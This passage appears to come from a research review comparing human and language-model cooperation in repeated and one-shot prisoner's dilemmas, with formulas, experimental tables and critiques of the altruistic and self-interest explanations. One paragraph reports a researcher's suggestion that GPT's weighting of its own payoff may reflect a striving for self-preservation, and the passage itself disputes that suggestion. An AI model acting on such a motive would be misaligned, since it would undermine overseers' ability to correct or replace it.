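| 48 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 45% | 68% | 89% | 88% |

In two games (R = 40 with δ = 0.5, and R = 32 with δ = 0.75), δ lies between the thresholds. Self-interested players could sustain cooperation in both, but people cooperated only about 20% of the time. This agrees with Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2018 survey of earlier experiments. Kasberger and colleagues summarise the survey as finding that the existence of a cooperative equilibrium is closer to a necessary condition for cooperation than to a sufficient one.

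Cooperation rises steeply, but without a jump, around the risk-dominance threshold. In the three games where δ is below the threshold, the cooperation rates are 8%, 19% and 21%. In the four games where δ is 0.08 to 0.15 above it, the rates are 36%, 45%, 52% and 60%. In the other five, where δ is at least 0.29 above it, they range from 68% to 89%. Near the threshold, cooperation is roughly 2 percentage points higher for each 0.01 increase in δ.

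### Where the rate crosses 50%

The same data also work as a payoff sweep. For a given δ, both formulas can be solved for R, and a straight line between neighbouring cooperation rates gives an estimate of where the human rate crosses 50%:

| δ | GRIM can sustain cooperation from R = | Cooperation is risk dominant from R = | Human rate crosses 50% at R = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 44 | above 48 |
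| 0.75 | 31.3 | 34.5 | about 38 |
| 0.9 | 27.5 | 28.8 | about 34 or 35 |
| 0.95 | 26.3 | 26.9 | below 32 |

People need a smaller reward to cooperate when the game is expected to last longer, as both theories predict. But where the data show cooperation overtaking defection, this happens at a reward about 4 to 6 points above the risk-dominance threshold. Dal Bó and Fréchette similarly concluded in 2011 that cooperation prevails only under stricter conditions than either threshold sets. A model that switches exactly at the risk-dominance threshold would therefore cooperate in some games where most human choices are to defect.

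These crossings are approximate because each cooperation rate comes from only 6 to 11 independent groups of players, and the standard deviation between groups within a single game was 5 to 18 percentage points. The fall from 89% to 88% in the last row of the rates is well within this noise. For R = 32 and δ = 0.95, the 2023 version of the paper gave a rate of 57% instead of 52%.

Forgiving partners may help explain why cooperation is low at R = 32. Kasberger and colleagues estimated the strategies that people used in the four new games, all with R at 40 or 48. Variants of tit-for-tat and GRIM made up 83% to 95% of them, and tit-for-tat was usually the more common. A tit-for-tat player resumes cooperation once the other player does, so the other player can defect once, accept S in the next round and then return to mutual cooperation. Over those two rounds, the defector gets T + δS instead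 of R + δR, which is a gain if δ is below (T − R)/(R − S). That threshold is 0.90 when R = 32 but only 0.36 when R = 40. If people at R = 32 also meet many tit-for-tat players, an occasional defection reduces their payoff little.

Payoffs had a much larger effect in the repeated games than in the one-shot games. Depending on δ, an increase of 0.1 in K goes with 9 to 12 percentage points more cooperation, compared with about 3 points in the experiments by Gächter and colleagues. At K = 0.18 and δ = 0.5, people cooperated only 8% of the time, compared with 33% to 50% in the one-shot game with the same K. Besides repetition, the repeated games also differed in that participants saw the results of every round and met many partners, so they could learn from experience, and R was the only payoff that varied.

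Since S was always 12, the twelve games cannot show whether people respond to it. Evidence on this comes from laboratory experiments by Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo. According to Blonski and colleagues, the experiments clearly falsified the threshold that ignores S and supported the one that includes it. Blonski worked on both the experiments and this assessment, so the assessment is not independent. It still suggests that varying the sucker payoff may affect cooperation in repeated games, even though it had almost no effect in one-shot games.

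### Cooperation below the threshold

People still cooperate in games where, in theory, they have little reason to. With R = 32 and δ = 0.5, even GRIM cannot sustain cooperation, yet people cooperated in 8% of their choices. In the main simulations by Kasberger and colleagues, Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error from their own earnings, never cooperated in the three games below the risk-dominance threshold. Some of the human cooperation probably comes from players who were still learning, because the rates include everyone's first games.

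In an online experiment with 1,847 participants, which ran from September 2023 to January 2024, Blonski and colleagues found more cooperation below the risk-dominance threshold than several earlier experiments had, including the one from 2011. The payoffs were T = 120, R = 90, P = 40 and S = 0, which give a K of 0.42, a GRIM threshold of 0.375 and a risk-dominance threshold of 0.583. Each participant played ten games with a δ of 0.4, 0.55 or 0.85. Cooperation increased with δ, but a significant share of people cooperated at 0.55 and even at 0.4. Blonski and colleagues suggest that the difference from earlier experiments may lie in the participants, since university laboratories mostly recruit students.

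The experiment also varied the partner. One group played against other people, another against a program that reproduced choices people had made in similar situations, and a third against a program that maximised its own earnings. All participants knew which kind of partner they had.

At every value of δ, people cooperated most with other people, less with the imitating program and least with the maximising one. The imitating program behaved much as people do, so its behaviour is unlikely to explain why participants cooperated less with it. They may have cared less about a program's earnings or expected it to cooperate less. If they cared less about its earnings, part of human cooperation in repeated games comes from concern for the partner, which K and δ do not capture.

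The maximising program, which learned by playing against the imitating one, came to cooperate in the first round exactly when δ was above the risk-dominance threshold. This suggests that the threshold is a good guide to when opening with cooperation earns more against people. However, the experiment used only three values of δ, so the same behaviour would fit any threshold between 0.55 and 0.85.

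### Rival indices

Risk dominance divides games into two classes, but cooperation keeps rising well beyond the threshold between them. In 2011, Dal Bó and Fréchette proposed a finer measure, the size of the basin of attraction of constant defection. This is the lowest probability of meeting a GRIM player at which GRIM earns as much as constant defection. Unlike risk dominance, it does not assume that the partner is equally likely to play either strategy.

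The measure compares two amounts. Against a partner who always defects, a GRIM player loses P − S. Against another GRIM player, GRIM earns more than constant defection by

A = (R − δP)/(1 − δ) − T

If p is the probability that the partner plays GRIM, the two strategies do equally well when pA = (1 − p)(P − S). Solving for p gives the size of the basin:

p = (P − S) / (P − S + A)

For R = 40 and δ = 0.75, A is 35 and P − S is 13, so p is 13/48, or 27%. Cooperating is worthwhile for a player who thinks the chance of a GRIM partner is above 27%. At δ = 0.5, A falls to 5 and p rises to 72%. Cooperation is risk dominant when p is at most 50%, so the earlier threshold is a special case of this index. If GRIM cannot sustain cooperation, p is set to 100%.

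Both measures rank the twelve games in nearly the same order as the human cooperation rates. The rank correlation is 0.97 for the distance between δ and the risk-dominance threshold, and 0.93 for the size of the basin (with the sign reversed, since a larger basin means less cooperation). Twelve games are too few to show which measure is better. Because only R and δ vary, almost any index that rises with both would also correlate strongly with cooperation.

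Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proposed another index, the kinetic log-ratio. It treats the share of GRIM players in a large population as a ball on a hill whose top is at p, the size of the basin. If the share is above p, GRIM earns more and the share moves towards 100%; if it is below p, it moves towards zero. Schaefer compares the energy the ball would gain on each side of the hill. The index predicts cooperation only if the energy on the cooperative side is at least δ/(1 − δ) times the energy on the other side.

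When δ is above 0.5, this condition is stricter than risk dominance. Risk dominance requires p to be below 50% at every δ, while Schaefer's formulas require it to be below about 40% at δ = 0.75, 31% at δ = 0.9 and 25% at δ = 0.95. A stricter condition is consistent with human behavior, since risk dominance alone is not enough to make most of people's choices cooperative. But all nine games above the risk-dominance threshold in the Kasberger data also meet the stricter condition, so they cannot distinguish the two.

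Schaefer tested the index on 24 combinations of payoffs and δ from Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2018 survey, using people's first choice in their seventh game. The two criteria disagreed about only one combination, for which the kinetic log-ratio predicted defection and fewer than half of the players cooperated. Schaefer acknowledges that a single case cannot settle which criterion predicts better.

### Why experience moves the threshold

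The size of the basin also helps explain how people change their behaviour from one game to the next. Players don't know at first how many others will cooperate, but they find out as they meet new partners, and they can see whether starting with cooperation or defection has earned them more. If the share of players willing to cooperate is above p, cooperating earns more than defecting, so more people do it. If the share is below p, cooperators lose points and some stop cooperating.

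Suppose half the players start by cooperating in each of two games with R = 40. Cooperation should spread at δ = 0.75, where p is 27%, and decline at δ = 0.5, where p is 72%. The cooperation rates would move far apart as players gain experience, so a payoff sweep with experienced players should show a steeper curve than one with beginners.

The four games that Kasberger and colleagues ran themselves fit the upward half of this account. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Online Appendix for Algorithmic Cooperation*, report cooperation separately for the first and last games that people played:

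| δ | R | Size of the basin, p | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 9% | 75% | 88% |
| 0.9 | 48 | 6% | 66% | 99% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 5% | 68% | 89% |
| 0.95 | 48 | 3% | 69% | 90% |

Cooperation began far above p in every game and rose further. At δ = 0.9, beginners cooperated less when the reward was higher, and only with experience did players cooperate more, as expected. With six groups per game, the difference among beginners may be chance, but it gives no sign that they responded to R. All four games strongly favour cooperation, so they do not test whether cooperation declines in games that don't. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment, cooperation fell to low levels as players gained experience in games where it could not be an equilibrium.

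Drew Fudenberg and Gustav Karreskog Rehbinder (2024) built a model of this kind of learning that predicts cooperation rates. The payoffs, δ and past experience affect only a player's choice in the first round of each game. After that, the choice depends only on what both players did in the previous round. Simulated players become more likely to open with cooperation if doing so has worked well in earlier games. In experiments not used to fit it, the model predicted cooperation at least as well as more complex machine-learning methods. It can also predict how cooperation changes when people play more games in a session.

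Any report of a human threshold for a repeated game should therefore state how many games people had played, as well as the payoffs and δ. A language model that gets each game in a new conversation has no earlier partners to learn from, so people's first games are the closest match. But most published human cooperation rates, including the averages for the twelve games above, come from people who had already played several games.

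## First view: models tolerate more temptation because they value the other player's payoff

Some language models cooperate more often than people do. One explanation is that these models have a prosocial disposition, a stable tendency to give weight to the other player's payoff even when they gain nothing by it. If so, a cooperation threshold measures that weight. A model that still cooperates at a temptation payoff where most people defect would be giving the other player's payoff more weight than most people do.

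### From a stopping point to a weight

Suppose a player adds a share α of the partner's payoff to its own. At α = 0 the player is selfish, and at α = 1 it counts both payoffs equally. If it expects the partner to cooperate, cooperating is worth R + αR and defecting is worth T + αS, so it cooperates as long as

T ≤ R + α(R − S)

With R = 3 and S = 0, the limit on T is 3 + 3α. A player who stops cooperating at T = 4 has an α of 1/3, and one who stops at T = 5 has an α of 2/3. At α = 1 the limit is T = 6, where the condition 2R > T + S fails, so a temptation sweep cannot measure weights above 1.

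Lowering S makes betrayal more harmful to the partner, so a player who values the partner's payoff tolerates a higher T. At S = −3, a player with α = 2/3 cooperates until T = 7. By contrast, a selfish player who follows the risk-dominance threshold in a repeated game stops cooperating at a lower T as S falls.

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a different motive, inequity aversion, in 1999. Their player dislikes unequal payoffs and loses β points, often called guilt, for every point by which it is ahead. Mutual cooperation leaves the players level, while betrayal puts the defector T − S ahead. With an expected cooperator, the player therefore cooperates if R ≥ T − β(T − S), which rearranges to

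β ≥ (T − R) / (T − S)

The right-hand side is the greed index, so the guilt a player needs to cooperate equals the game's greed. If a model stops cooperating at T = 5, that implies β = 0.4. Greed is below one half in every game where 2R > T + S, so a player with β = 0.5 never gives in to temptation in those games.

A temptation sweep against a reliable cooperator can't distinguish altruism from inequity aversion, because some value of α and some value of β can each explain any point where cooperation stops. The two motives predict different choices when the partner is likely to defect. An inequity-averse player defects too, since cooperating would reduce its payoff and leave it with less than its partner. An altruist may still cooperate, because it gives up P − S while the partner gains T − P. Cooperating is worthwhile for it if α is at least (P − S)/(T − P), which is only 1/4 in the familiar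 game.

### Why the player's expectations matter

Let q be the probability that the partner cooperates, as the player sees it. Raising T by one point makes defection more attractive by q, because the player collects the extra point only if the partner cooperates. It also makes cooperation more attractive by α(1 − q), because a defecting partner collects the extra point instead. The second effect is larger when

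α > q / (1 − q)

A player with α = 2/3 meets this condition if q is below 0.4. Such a player becomes more willing to cooperate as T rises, which is the opposite of the usual pattern. Inequity aversion with β below 1 doesn't produce this reversal, because a larger T only widens the gap between the players' payoffs.

The weight α implied by a stopping point also depends on how likely the player thinks the partner is to cooperate. In the familiar game, stopping at T = 5 implies α = 0.67 for a player who is certain the partner will cooperate, 0.56 for one who thinks the chance is 80%, and 0.43 for one who thinks it is 50%. A model and a person who stop at the same payoff may therefore value their partners' payoffs differently. To estimate α, an experimenter has to ask what the player expects or tell the player what the partner has done.

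### Early comparisons with people

The best-known evidence comes from outdated models. Brookins and DeBacker (2023) had GPT-3.5 play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with options named A and B. *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (Lu, Aleta and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model cooperated 65.4% of the time on average, compared with 37% in a meta-analysis of human experiments.

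About 28% of the replies contained no clear choice. If the 65.4% cooperation rate excludes them, counting them all as defections would lower it to 47%, which is still above the human average. The choice of human baseline matters more, because people cooperated 77% of the time in one of the games that Gächter and colleagues tested, so 65% would be ordinary for people at some payoffs. The prompt also asked the model to pretend to be a human, so the answers may reflect how GPT-3.5 portrays people instead of any weight it gives to the other player's payoff.

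Mei and colleagues (2024), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, compared ChatGPT with tens of thousands of people in a range of behavioural games. Where the chatbots differed from typical people, they tended to be more altruistic and cooperative. Mei and colleagues estimated that the chatbots acted as if they were maximising the average of their own and their partner's payoffs. This corresponds to α = 1, at which a player would tolerate temptation up to T = 6 in the familiar game.

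Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds against opponents that defected at random, at different rates. None of the models tended to defect first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do and were especially forgiving when the opponent defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 exploited its opponents unless they always cooperated.

A random opponent is no more likely to cooperate after the other player cooperates, so defecting earns more in every round. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 therefore earned fewer points by forgiving defections, as the altruistic view predicts. However, a selfish player might also have kept cooperating if it mistakenly thought the opponent was responding to its choices.

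### GPT in a sequential game

In a sequential game, the second player knows whether the first cooperated. *Decoding GPT's hidden "rationality" of cooperation* (Bauer, Liebich and colleagues, 2023) used such a game with T = 50, R = 30, P = 10 and S = 5. It tested GPT-3.5 in June 2023 and GPT-4 in August 2023, with 200 replies from each. The prompt gave the model no goal. In a single reply, the model chose an opening move, estimated how a human would respond to each opening, and chose its own responses to cooperation and to defection. People had played the same game in an earlier experiment by Miettinen and colleagues (2020).

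GPT-4 opened by cooperating in 88% of its replies, compared with 57% of people and 24% of the replies from GPT-3.5. The responses are more informative about altruism, since the second mover has nothing to guess and no later round to protect. In this game, a player with a fixed α returns cooperation if α is at least 20/25 = 0.8, and cooperates with a defector if α is at least 5/40 = 0.125. The last column of the table follows from these two limits:

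| Second mover's plan | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People | Fixed α that produces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 35.5% | 64% | 9% | 0.8 or more |
| Cooperate only with a defector | 34% | 4.5% | 6% | 0.125 to 0.8 |
| Always defect | 1% | 2.5% | 47% | below 0.125 |
| Cooperate only with a cooperator | 29.5% | 29% | 38% | none |

Adding the first and last rows shows that GPT-4 returned cooperation in 93% of its replies, while 47% of people did. Betrayal would have raised GPT-4's payoff from 30 to 50. Its high rate of returned cooperation is stronger evidence for the altruistic view than a high cooperation rate in a simultaneous game, because neither self-interest nor optimism about the partner can explain it.

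However, altruism with a fixed weight cannot explain the replies in the last row. Helping only those who have cooperated requires something like guilt (here a β of at least 0.44) or a wish to reciprocate. Most people who cooperated at all did so only with those who had cooperated, whereas GPT-4 usually cooperated with defectors as well.

Bauer and colleagues explain the behaviour with a model of conditional welfare, based on work by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which players care about both fairness and efficiency. They inferred a goal from the second moves in each reply, then checked whether the opening move and stated expectations fitted that goal. Both fitted in 84.5% of GPT-3.5's replies, 97% of GPT-4's and 79.2% of the human cases. Pure self-interest explained the models' choices poorly. Bauer and colleagues conclude that GPT pursues social welfare more consistently than people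 do.

A reply that always cooperates as second mover passes the test easily. By the simple altruism formula, such a reply has an α of at least 0.8. Opening with cooperation is then the best choice unless the player thinks a human is more than 75% likely to cooperate even after the player defects. Replies that opened with cooperation and always cooperated as second mover made up 63.5% of GPT-4's total, so much of the 97% was nearly guaranteed. The model also wrote all five answers as one text, and a model that stays consistent with its own earlier text will look as if it has a consistent goal.

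In *GPT cooperates more than humans, finds research*, a summary for the University of Mannheim, Bauer adds that GPT gave more weight to its own payoff than to the human's and suggests that this may indicate a striving for self-preservation. But any α below 1 has the same effect, so the choices give no particular reason to assume a survival motive. *Can GPT Mimic Human Preferences?*, a revision of the 2023 paper, reports that GPT-4 Turbo also cooperated more than people and expected too much cooperation from them.

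### Newer models differ by provider and generation

If training gave all language models a prosocial disposition, recent models should be similarly cooperative. The rates that Affonso reported in April 2026, which pool ten games, vary too much for that:

| Model family | Cooperation rate by model |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, small models | GPT-4o Mini 50%, GPT-4.1 Mini 39%, GPT-5 Mini 6% |
| OpenAI, larger models | GPT-4.1 54%, GPT-5.3 23%, GPT-5.4 48% |
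| Google, Flash models | Gemini 2.0 8%, Gemini 2.5 29%, Gemini 3 57% |
| Google, Pro models | Gemini 3 56%, Gemini 3.1 36% |
| Anthropic, small model | Claude Haiku 4.5 40% |
| Anthropic, larger models | Sonnet 4.5 69%, Opus 4.5 70%, Sonnet 4.6 71%, Opus 4.6 72% |

Affonso describes OpenAI's models as becoming less cooperative across generations and Google's as becoming more cooperative. The Mini and Flash models follow these trends, but GPT-5.4 cooperated about twice as often as GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro. These reversals suggest that cooperation depends on how a company trained each model, and that neither capability nor release date predicts it. A supporter of the altruistic view would therefore have to defend it separately for each model.

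Part of the gap between Anthropic's small and larger models may come from their partners. The larger models played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while Haiku also played against other language models. Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds and Haiku's in 50%. Based on how Haiku responded to cooperation and defection, partners as cooperative as Opus's would have raised its cooperation rate by about 14 points, nearly half of the gap. However, Opus was partly responsible for its partners' cooperation, because tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move.

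The last of the ten announced rounds provides better evidence, because models then had no future cooperation to protect. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated in 56% to 59% of these rounds. According to Affonso, people usually cooperate in 10% to 20% of the final rounds of such games. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 had cooperated much like the Claude models through round nine, but in round ten Gemini 3 Pro fell from 54% to zero and GPT-4.1 fell from 47% to 1.5%.

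Affonso suggests that Anthropic's larger models treat cooperation as an end in itself, but cautions that they may simply not have applied backward induction. Defecting in the last round doesn't require backward induction, though, because a selfish player only has to notice that no rounds remain.

The Claude models cooperated selectively. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 93% of rounds after its partner had cooperated and in 4.5% of rounds after its partner had defected. This is closer to inequity aversion or reciprocity than to altruism with a large fixed weight on the partner's payoff. The Claude models also mentioned fairness more often in their written reasoning. Opus 4.6 used the word "fairness" 4.7 times per 1,000 words, compared with 1.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.2 for GPT-5 Nano. These counts are weak evidence of a motive, because a model can mention fairness without basing its choice on it.

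### A high cooperation rate is not a threshold

None of these comparisons found the payoff at which a model stops cooperating. If a player cooperates at T = 5 when it expects the other player to cooperate, its α is at least 2/3 but could be much higher. Few experimenters have changed the payoffs in steps, as Pal and colleagues did in 2026 with the cost of cooperating.

A model may cooperate often without valuing the other player's payoff. A model that picks at random cooperates half the time at every T, which is more than the human average of 37%. Something similar happened in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3-30B. Its prisoner's dilemma had T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, and the models could either choose an option or give a probability for each.

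With these payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point and raises the partner's by 2, whatever the partner does. An altruist should therefore cooperate if α is at least 1/2 and defect otherwise, regardless of what it expects the partner to do. In the one-shot game, the newer models almost always defected, including those that did not reason before answering. GPT-4o, from May 2024, cooperated about half the time. The average payoff of 1.097 implies that the six models cooperated only about 10% of the time overall, so most of the cooperation came from GPT-4o.

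GPT-4o's explanations don't support the altruistic view either. In some cases, it recognised that one option was dominant but still randomised to "stay unpredictable". Randomising is a mistake when defecting always earns more, but an experimenter who saw only the cooperation rate could take it for generosity. Some of the cooperation that earlier experimenters found in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have had similar causes.

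Tewolde and colleagues also had the models play the same game repeatedly, with a continuation probability of 0.8. Cooperation rose to about 77%, with later rounds weighted less because the game might end before them. K is 1/3 here, so cooperation is risk dominant once the continuation probability reaches 0.67, and a selfish player has good reason to cooperate at 0.8. GPT-5.2 classified the models' reasoning, and the most common justifications for cooperating were the model's own payoff and equilibrium play. Self-interest predicts this shift from defecting in the one-shot game to cooperating in the repeated one, whereas a player with an α of 1/2 or more would have cooperated in both.

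The same contrast appears in *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a laboratory experiment in which 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with no fixed last round, most of them against GPT-5.2. The model started by cooperating and rarely defected first. Those who played it might have thought it generous, but it defected in the one-shot games of Tewolde and colleagues.

### What supporters can reply

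Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points. A model that defects under this instruction may only be following it, even if it values the other player's payoff. *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) shows that such instructions can have a large effect. Over five rounds, two GPT players cooperated nearly 100% of the time when both were told to care about fairness, but less than 10% of the time when both were told to be selfish.

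This reply makes the evidence from the one-shot games much weaker, because defection under a selfish instruction is no evidence of what a model does without one. But the reply doesn't show that the newer models would have cooperated without the instruction. Affonso gave no such goal, and GPT-5 Nano still cooperated only 1.5% of the time. Tewolde and colleagues tested only one of Anthropic's larger models, Sonnet 4.5. In Affonso's data, it cooperated in the last round 32% of the time, compared with 56% to 59% for the other three. Nobody has yet shown that those three would defect in a one-shot game with neutral instructions.

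Supporters can also point to games in which generosity never pays. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), a review of economic experiments, notes that a player who wants only money would keep everything. *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism* (2023) reports that the most advanced of several OpenAI models shared about as generously as people do. When nobody else was involved and the model picked its own payoff from a range, it chose the maximum in 92% of trials, so its sharing was not just a failure to see which option paid more.

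The same model gave substantially less to the human experimenter or to a charity than to another AI system. If how much it values a partner's payoff depends on who the partner is, we can't assume that it stops cooperating with a person at the same level of temptation as with another model.

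## Second view: models work out when cooperation pays

A model may keep cooperating as temptation rises, without caring about its partner, because it has worked out that cooperation earns it more points up to a certain payoff and fewer beyond it. On this view, a cooperation threshold shows how a model reasons about incentives. Such a model should cooperate in a long game and defect in a single round.

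Most of the models that Tewolde and colleagues tested did so, but they had been instructed to maximise their own points. Pal, Mallela and colleagues gave no such instruction in the main experiments of *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (January 2026). The paper reported results from about 40,000 requests to Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, all of which have since been replaced by newer models.

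### Asking for a whole strategy

Pal and colleagues asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The answers form a memory-one strategy, a rule that gives the chance of cooperating in each of these five situations. They could use this rule to calculate how the model would do against any opponent. Most experimenters instead let a model play and count its choices.

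Each model read a prompt about an interaction with another agent over "several rounds", with two options called L and R and a final reward equal to the total number of points. It had to reply with a single letter and no explanation. Each model answered each question 50 times, at settings that keep replies fairly constant. L always stood for cooperation and always came first, so a habit of choosing L would look like cooperation.

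With the familiar payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the models cooperated at these rates:

| Previous round | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first round) | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Both cooperated | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only the partner defected | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| Only the model defected | 100% | 2% | 0% | 54% | 98% |
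| Both defected | 100% | 42% | 0% | 100% | 56% |
| Closest known strategy | Forgiver | Win-stay, lose-shift | GRIM | Forgiver | Generous tit-for-tat |

Forgiver defects only after a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last choice if that earned T or R and switches otherwise, so it cooperates after mutual cooperation and after mutual defection. Generous tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move but sometimes cooperates after the partner defects.

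Any two of these models would usually cooperate throughout a game, so their cooperation rates would not show how differently they treat a defector. Asking a model about only one previous round can also miss part of its strategy. When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds to Claude, it defected even after mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it the round before.

### Raising the cost of cooperating

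Pal and colleagues varied the payoffs across 11 games with R = 10, S = 0, T = 10 + x and P = x, where x takes every whole number from 0 to 10. Whatever the partner does, the model gives up x points by cooperating instead of defecting, and the partner gains 10.

T and P rise together, which means that the sweep can't show which of them a model responds to. The K-index is

K = (10 − x) / (10 + x)

It falls from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 10, while greed and fear stay equal to each other. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only for x from 1 to 9, because at x = 0 a player loses nothing by cooperating, and at x = 10 mutual cooperation earns no more than mutual defection.

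In the nine prisoner's dilemmas, every model except Gemini opened with cooperation at least 96% of the time. All five cooperated at least 98% of the time after mutual cooperation. Judged by their first moves, four of the models therefore have no threshold in this range. What changed, for most of them, was how they responded to defection:

- **Claude Sonnet 4** played Forgiver at every x up to 9. Only at x = 10 did it stop returning to cooperation after mutual defection, which turned its strategy into tit-for-tat.
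- **GPT-4o** moved from win-stay, lose-shift to something close to GRIM. Its cooperation after mutual defection fell from 94% at x = 1 to 10% at x = 2 and stayed at or below 10%.
- **Gemini 2.5 Pro** made the same change more gradually, from 72% at x = 1 to 24% at x = 3 and zero at x = 4. It also opened with cooperation less often, falling from 92% at x = 1 to 10% at x = 9.
- **GPT-5** cooperated after mutual defection 98% of the time at x = 1 and 48% at x = 9. After exploiting its partner, it returned to cooperation 64% of the time at x = 1 and 22% at x = 9.
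- **Llama 3.3** moved up and down. After the partner had exploited it, it cooperated 86% of the time at x = 1, 26% at x = 2, 60% at x = 3, 10% at x = 5 and 44% at x = 8, swings too large to put down to chance with 50 replies.

Pal and colleagues describe GPT-5 as approaching constant defection at very high costs. This is true only at x = 10, where the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. At x = 9, GPT-5 still cooperated in the first round in 48 of 50 replies, and it always cooperated after a round in which both players had cooperated.

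Gemini is the only model whose rate of opening with cooperation falls below 50% within the prisoner's dilemmas, from 56% at x = 7 to 48% at x = 8. Risk dominance can explain a switch there. Cooperation is risk-dominant when the expected number of rounds is at least 1/K, which is 5.7 at x = 7 and 9 at x = 8. A self-interested player that took "several rounds" to mean six to nine would therefore stop opening with cooperation at about the same point. At x = 9, 1/K is 19, so the other four models' cooperative openings make sense for such a player only if it expects at least 19 rounds. Because the prompt doesn't give an exact length, those openings are not clearly mistakes.

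The sweep is also evidence against the models having a large fixed concern for the partner. A player that puts a fixed weight α on the partner's payoff gains 10α by cooperating and loses x, so in any single round it cooperates if α is at least x/10, whatever the partner did before. At x = 1, a player that cooperates loses one point and gives the partner ten, yet every model except Llama defected in all 50 replies after the partner had exploited it. A self-interested player might defect here to deter further defections, and a player that cares about fairness might also defect.

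### How much forgiveness an equilibrium allows

Pal and colleagues call a strategy a partner if it always cooperates with a copy of itself and no opponent can earn more against it by playing some other strategy. With a few exceptions, the models' strategies in the sweep were partners only up to x = 5.

Win-stay, lose-shift shows where this limit comes from. Two such players cooperate in every round. If one of them defects, it gets T. The other player has just received S and switches to defection, while the defector stays with its successful choice, so both get P in the next round. Both then switch back to cooperation. Over the two rounds, the defector has earned T + P instead of 2R, so the strategy deters defection only if

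2R > T + P

In this sweep, 2R is 20 and T + P is 10 + 2x, so the condition holds when x is below 5. At x = 5 the defector breaks even, so the strategy is still an equilibrium if the game never ends. But any chance that the game ends makes the early gain from T worth more than the later loss. Forgiver has the same limit because it also punishes a defection for only one round.

The familiar payoffs are exactly on this boundary because 2R and T + P both equal 6, so Claude's strategy was an equilibrium in the endless game but not when each round had a 1% chance of being the last.

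The same reasoning gives a limit for the other strategies. Suppose a model meets a partner who always defects and cooperates with it in a share f of the rounds. The defector earns 10 + x in those rounds and x in the rest, or x + 10f on average. This must not exceed the 10 points it could have earned by cooperating, so f can be at most 1 − x/10. For example, at x = 7 GPT-5 always defects after being exploited and returns to cooperation 44% of the time after mutual defection. It would therefore cooperate with a constant defector in 31% of rounds, just above the limit of 30%. The table gives this share for each model, calculated from its answers:

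| | x = 1 | x = 3 | x = 5 | x = 7 | x = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest share that deters defection | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42% | 19% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 49% | 43% | 31% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 | 87% | 71% | 49% | 53% | 37% |

GPT-5 became less forgiving as the limit fell, but not quickly enough above x = 6. Claude did not adjust at all, which would have lost it points. In a simulated game at x = 9 with a 1% stopping probability, Claude's strategy scored 5.0 points a round against Gemini's, which scored 13.6. Claude would have scored about 9 by always defecting.

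GPT-4o's strategy stayed below the limit throughout, but this is weak evidence that it calculated anything. It lost most of its forgiveness between x = 1 and x = 2, where the limit still allowed it to cooperate with a constant defector in 80% of rounds. A model that calculated the limit would not have needed to change before x = 5.

### Four situations in which defection pays

Some of the experiments by Pal and colleagues leave a self-interested player little or no reason to cooperate. They give the view a harder test than games in which several strategies are reasonable. The table shows how often each model cooperated:

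| Situation | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single round | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| The last of ten announced rounds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| First round at x = 10 | 100% | 28% | 100% | 16% | 100% |
| First round with a 50% stopping probability | 100% | 20% or 46% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The single-round game had the usual payoffs, and the prompt stated that there would be no further interaction. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 had always opened with cooperation when the game had several rounds, but they defected every time in the single-round game. The prompt did not tell them to be selfish, so supporters of the altruistic view cannot attribute the defection to the instructions. If concern for the partner had driven the earlier cooperation, it should have led these models to cooperate in the single round too. Llama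 chose L, the cooperative move, in all 50 replies, which could mean unconditional generosity or just a preference for the label L.

In the ten-round games, each model played each of the others once and itself once, for 15 games in all. When told the game would last exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth in all five of its games. This earned it 32 points instead of 30 in each game against another model. The other four models cooperated to the end. When told the game would last at least ten rounds, all five cooperated throughout.

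No model defected before the tenth round, so none fully followed backward induction. Defecting earlier would not have helped GPT-5, because defecting only in the last round is the best reply to a partner who cooperates until someone defects.

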